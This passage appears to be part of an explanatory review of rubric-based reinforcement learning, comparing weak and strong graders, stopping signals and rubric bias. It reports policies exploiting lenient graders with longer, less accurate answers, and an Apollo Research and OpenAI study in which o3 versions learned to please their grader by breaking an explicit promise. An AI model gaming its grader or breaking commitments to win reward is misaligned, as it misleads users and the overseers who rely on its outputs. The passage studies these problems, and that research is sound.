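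HealthBench gives better evidence of harm because its rubrics were not used in training. Mahmoud and colleagues tested the medical policies on 1,000 of its conversations, with GPT-4.1 as the grader.

| Training step | HealthBench score, weak grader | HealthBench score, strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| 50 | 24.5% | 24.5% |
| 100 | 25.5% | 26.6% |
| 200 | 29.3% | 30.3% |
| 350 | 28.5% | 31.9% |
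| 450 | 27.7% | 31.6% |

The weak-grader policy peaked at step 200, while the score from its own grader kept rising almost to the end. The researchers describe the later loss as a quarter of the gain, but by the scores they list, it was about a fifth. The strong-grader policy improved until about step 350 and then held steady. The weak-grader curve rises and falls like Gao's, but the fall is shallow. After more than twice as many steps as it took to peak, the policy was still well above its starting point.

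The researchers repeated the weak-grader medical run with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The larger policies earned higher scores from the panel, but the share of rejected credits again started near 39 percent and rose by about 25 percentage points. They ran each configuration only once, so small differences between runs could be due to chance.

The panel is also imperfect. On a separate set of answers that medical and science experts had marked, its three members matched the experts no better than gpt-oss-120b did. All four scored between 79 and 81 on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, while GPT-4o-mini scored about 75. Some of the credits the panel rejected in the strong-grader runs may therefore have been correct.

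### How the graders went wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues had language models explain and sort all 53,447 wrongly credited cases. In 36 percent, the criterion had several parts and the grader accepted an answer that met only some of them. For instance, an answer might list three examples without explaining each one as required. In 35 percent, the grader gave credit for something the answer only implied. In the remaining 29 percent, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the right topic in place of the specific claim.

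The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. Rubric writers could probably prevent some of these errors by splitting criteria that contain an "and", but the study did not test this.

### Knowing when to stop

Gao's experiments left developers without a way to find the peak. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no outside judge. At each checkpoint they put the rubric in the policy's prompt and had it write answers. They then measured the average log-probability per token that the same policy gave those answers, with the rubric in the prompt and without it:

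gap = log-probability without the rubric − log-probability with the rubric

The gap is normally negative. It moves toward zero as the policy learns to write, without seeing the rubric, what it would have written if shown the rubric. The gap stopped closing partway through training with the weak graders but kept closing with the strong ones. In all four main runs, it came closest to zero within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. A developer could therefore stop training when the gap is closest to zero, without paying for frontier judges.

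### Are cheap graders good enough?

Plesner and colleagues drew a more optimistic conclusion about weak graders in September 2026. They screened 52 models as graders and used 12 of them to train Qwen3 policies with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The prompts came from HealthBench and from PRBench, a similar benchmark for law and finance. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 then scored the policies.

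Gemma 4 26B, an inexpensive open model, was one of the best graders. The 8B policy trained with it scored an average of 1 point below the best result in each comparison and captured 95 percent of the available improvement. Grading 1,000 HealthBench tasks cost 45 cents with Gemma and $133 with Claude Opus 4.6. The candidate graders included Grok 4.20, a strong, expensive model, but the researchers did not train a policy with any of the three reference judges, so they could not compare Gemma with those judges as a grader for training.

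They also picked Gemma after seeing how the policies turned out. When they instead chose the cheapest grader with at least 80 percent accuracy, the policies averaged 2.7 points below the best. On the full HealthBench test set, the gap was 6.2 points, more than half of the available improvement.

Agreement with the reference judges poorly predicted which graders would train better policies. The small open model gpt-oss-20b agreed with them more often than Grok 4.20 did, but the 8B policy scored 37 percent on HealthBench after training with gpt-oss-20b and 46 percent after training with Grok. Part of the reason may be that GRPO compares each answer only with others to the same prompt. If a grader wrongly passes a criterion for all eight answers to a prompt, every score rises by the same amount and the mistake doesn't affect what the policy learns, but a mistake on only one of the eight can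 change their order. Agreement counts every mistaken verdict equally, whether or not it changes the order.

Training with some graders made policies worse. The 1.7B policy ended well below its starting score after training with LFM2 24B, which agreed least with the reference judges among the graders compared on the hard HealthBench tasks. An 8B policy that graded its own answers also got worse, even though as a grader it agreed with the reference judges about as often as Gemma 4 26B did.

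The two studies differ mainly in training length. Plesner's runs lasted about 100 steps and produced about 96,000 answers, whereas each of Mahmoud's medical runs produced about a million. After 50 steps, Mahmoud's policies had written roughly 100,000 answers, and the weak and strong graders had led to the same HealthBench score. A weak grader may therefore be good enough for a short run but fail in a long one. Plesner and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to longer training and that they did not test for reward hacking directly. Their reference judges also applied the same kind of rubric as the training graders, so the judges would have missed a decline in any quality the rubrics left out.

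Rubrics seem to make weak graders more usable. Gunjal and colleagues found that rubrics helped smaller graders, and that a grader's size mattered less when it used a rubric than when it gave a plain rating.

### Leaving less to the grader

Another approach is to have a program check whatever it can. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, did this at Huawei with Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, an open model that answers questions about charts, diagrams and photographs. When a criterion depends on a value that a program can check, such as a time or a number, a language model only extracts the value from the answer, and the program compares it with the correct one. The extracting model doesn't see the correct value, because it might copy it instead of reading the answer.

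A language model judges the other criteria without seeing the image. If it could see the image, it might work out the solution itself and credit an answer that never states that solution. Failing any essential criterion reduces the whole reward to zero, so points for additional criteria can't make up for it.

To test the grader, the researchers wrote 1,000 bad answers. The grader wrongly credited 18.0 percent of the answers designed to fool it when a program did the checking, and 21.2 percent when a model did everything. It wrongly credited 11.5 and 15.1 percent of the answers that never reached a conclusion. The two versions were about equally accurate on ordinary answers (95.0 and 95.3 percent), so a standard accuracy test would not have revealed the difference.

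The best rubric-trained policy averaged 78.2 percent over 15 benchmarks, up from 73.5 percent before training. Training on the same data with only a check of the final answer reached 77.4 percent, so most of the gain did not depend on rubrics. Across three training sets, rubrics added between 0.8 and 1.7 points. Policies trained with rubrics also kept performing well for longer, whereas those trained on final answers often leveled off or declined. Yu and colleagues chose the best checkpoint of each run using the same 15 benchmarks, which inflates the scores of both methods.

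Their questions have definite answers, and a program could check about 61 percent of the criteria in the grader's training data. It could check far fewer of the criteria for medical advice or an essay, so this remedy helps least with the tasks that most need rubrics.

### What a strong grader did not cure

Even an accurate grader can reward a worse answer if the rubric leaves something out. Mahmoud and colleagues tested for this by having the panel compare answers from the trained policy with answers from the starting model. They used the medical policy trained with the strong grader. With the rubric, the judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8 percent of prompts. Without it, the same judges preferred the starting model on 78.4 percent. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7:

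| Quality | Starting model | After rubric training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The researchers blame the rubrics. They classified about 13,000 criteria and found that 90.2 percent of the weight was on things an answer should contain, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or advice to see a doctor. Another 8.6 percent was on things to avoid, such as false statements. It is easier to list what a good answer should include than to anticipate every way an answer can be misleading or padded.

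The weights gave the policy little incentive to meet the "avoid" criteria, since failing all of them would have lowered its score by only 4.4 points out of 100. Training raised the share of "include" criteria met from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, which added about 13 points, while the share of "avoid" criteria met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent.

The average answer grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. Answers that met more of the "include" criteria tended to contain more false claims, but the proportion of claims that were false hardly changed. The trained policy seems to have made more false claims mainly because it made more claims overall. These are correlations, and the researchers did not retrain the policy with reweighted rubrics to test their explanation.

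The instructions for the comparison without rubrics probably widened the gap, because they told the judges to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a short, fully accurate answer. This standard favored the starting model's shorter answers. No human raters compared the two models. Still, all three judges found the trained policy's answers less accurate as well as longer.

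The decline was much smaller on HealthBench, where physicians had put 22.5 percent of the weight on things to avoid, with the overall rating falling from 4.64 to 4.41. The strong grader also reduced the decline, by roughly half in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 points in science. Even so, the judges without a rubric preferred the science policy to its starting model in only 37.6 percent of comparisons.

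The stopping signal did not detect this decline because it measures only how well the policy has learned the rubric. With the strong grader, the gap kept closing even as the judges without a rubric found the answers getting worse.

Human raters had favored answers that were long and sounded confident. In the rubric experiments, the bias came from the list of criteria, and it could persist no matter how carefully the grader applied them.

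### Expert writing against model writing

Meta's researchers found a similar bias in judges stronger than any Mahmoud trained against. Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) reports on the experiment, which Meta described in a September 2026 blog post. The researchers removed the abstract, introduction, related-work section or conclusion from published computer science papers and had a model write a replacement of about the same length. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 both wrote and judged, and the judges saw each pair in both orders. The judges preferred the model-written section in 63.5 to 84.6 percent of comparisons, depending on which model wrote and which judged.

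When GPT-5.6 wrote a rubric for each task in the usual way, the model's section scored higher every time. According to Meta, these rubrics tended to penalize deliberate omissions and reward breadth and fluent prose. Mahmoud's policies learned the same preference for completeness, but here it appeared before any training and without a difference in length.

The finding rests on the assumption that the published sections were better, which the comparison could not test. The study in which people ranked human summaries against those of recent models gives this assumption some support, since the human summaries usually ranked higher.

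To address this, Meta's researchers changed the instructions for writing rubrics. They collected expert passages and model-written alternatives, then revised the instructions until the experts scored higher. On five papers held out from this process, the model's sections initially scored 4.2 points higher than the experts' sections, but after seven rounds of revision the experts' sections scored 2.76 points higher. The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-27B on the new rubrics and repeated the process to find weaknesses in the improved writer. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a later Meta paper, includes rubrics aligned with human experts in a broader plan for research agents that work with people.

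In blind comparisons, the researchers preferred the trained model's sections of their own papers to the untrained model's by 16 to 2, and readers preferred its stories by 19 to 1. But these 38 judgements are thin support, and the researchers made nearly half of them. Training on Wikipedia articles helped much less, raising the model's score from 2.7 to 4.0 on a scale where human writing scores 10. GPT-5.6 scored 7.9. Meta attributes this partly to the limits of the Qwen model that graded its writing during training. Novaknown notes that nobody outside Meta had tested the method by late September.

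### Did the models learn anything new?

Early human feedback mostly made better use of abilities that models already had, and one of Mahmoud's checks suggests the same about rubric training. When the starting model answered with the rubric in its prompt, the panel's average score for the medical answers rose from 0.25 to 0.75 without any training. Reinforcement learning with the weak grader never raised that score above 0.38 when the policy answered without seeing the rubric. In science, putting the rubric in the prompt raised the score from 0.30 to 0.65, and training reached 0.36.

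The model could therefore satisfy most of the rubric criteria once it had seen them, though the comparison overstates what it could already do. About half of the rubric weight was on specific assertions, such as that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy. A rubric containing that sentence gives the model the fact as well as showing that the answer should include it.

Tests with answer keys also show only small gains from rubrics, both on Gunjal's multiple-choice science questions and on Yu's benchmarks.

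Surge AI, which supplies training data, reports a more encouraging result. It trained a model on single requests with a median of 19 criteria each and tested it on conversations with several turns. The score for keeping to earlier instructions rose by 22.1 percentage points, and the score for following a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) rose by 12.4. Surge suggests that tracking many requirements is the same skill whether they arrive in one request or over nine turns.

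If that is right, rubric training improves on a weakness of early human-feedback training, since InstructGPT did worse when a request combined several constraints. But the result comes from a company with a commercial interest in such data, and the gain is in satisfying stated requirements, which is what the rubrics rewarded.

### Evidence from larger models

A frontier policy might find a grader's weak points sooner than these small models did. It might also gain less from exploiting them, because it can satisfy more criteria without doing so. Research on the largest systems gives only indirect evidence, because it did not test rubric training.

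The research group Epoch AI tested frontier models on 11 tasks from its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65 percent on Epoch's grading rubric (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). When Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models, none of the six met the standard it expects of its employees (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

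Even the two models that lead Epoch's index of benchmark scores fell below an employee's standard on realistic work. Because developers combine many training methods, the results can't show whether rubrics helped or hurt.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to please its grader. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a run without safety training, and fine-tuned two copies of each on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that valued honesty. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. A model that ignores its grader should side with the leadership in both cases.

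Both copies then received a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise. Late in training, the copy that had learned that graders reward task completion broke the promise 87 percent of the time, and the copy that had learned the opposite broke it 9 percent of the time. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. Across 14 coding evaluations, the models' tendency to side with the grader also rose on average during training, although the strength of the trend varied.

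The o3 results show that a policy can come to depend on its beliefs about the grader, and o3 is far more capable than the models in the rubric experiments. Højmark and colleagues point out that when the grader rewards the right thing, such a policy behaves identically to one that pursues what its developers intend. Training a policy with rubrics on a wider range of prompts would therefore not necessarily remove the problem, since a policy that correctly guesses what the grader will credit earns a high reward on those prompts too.
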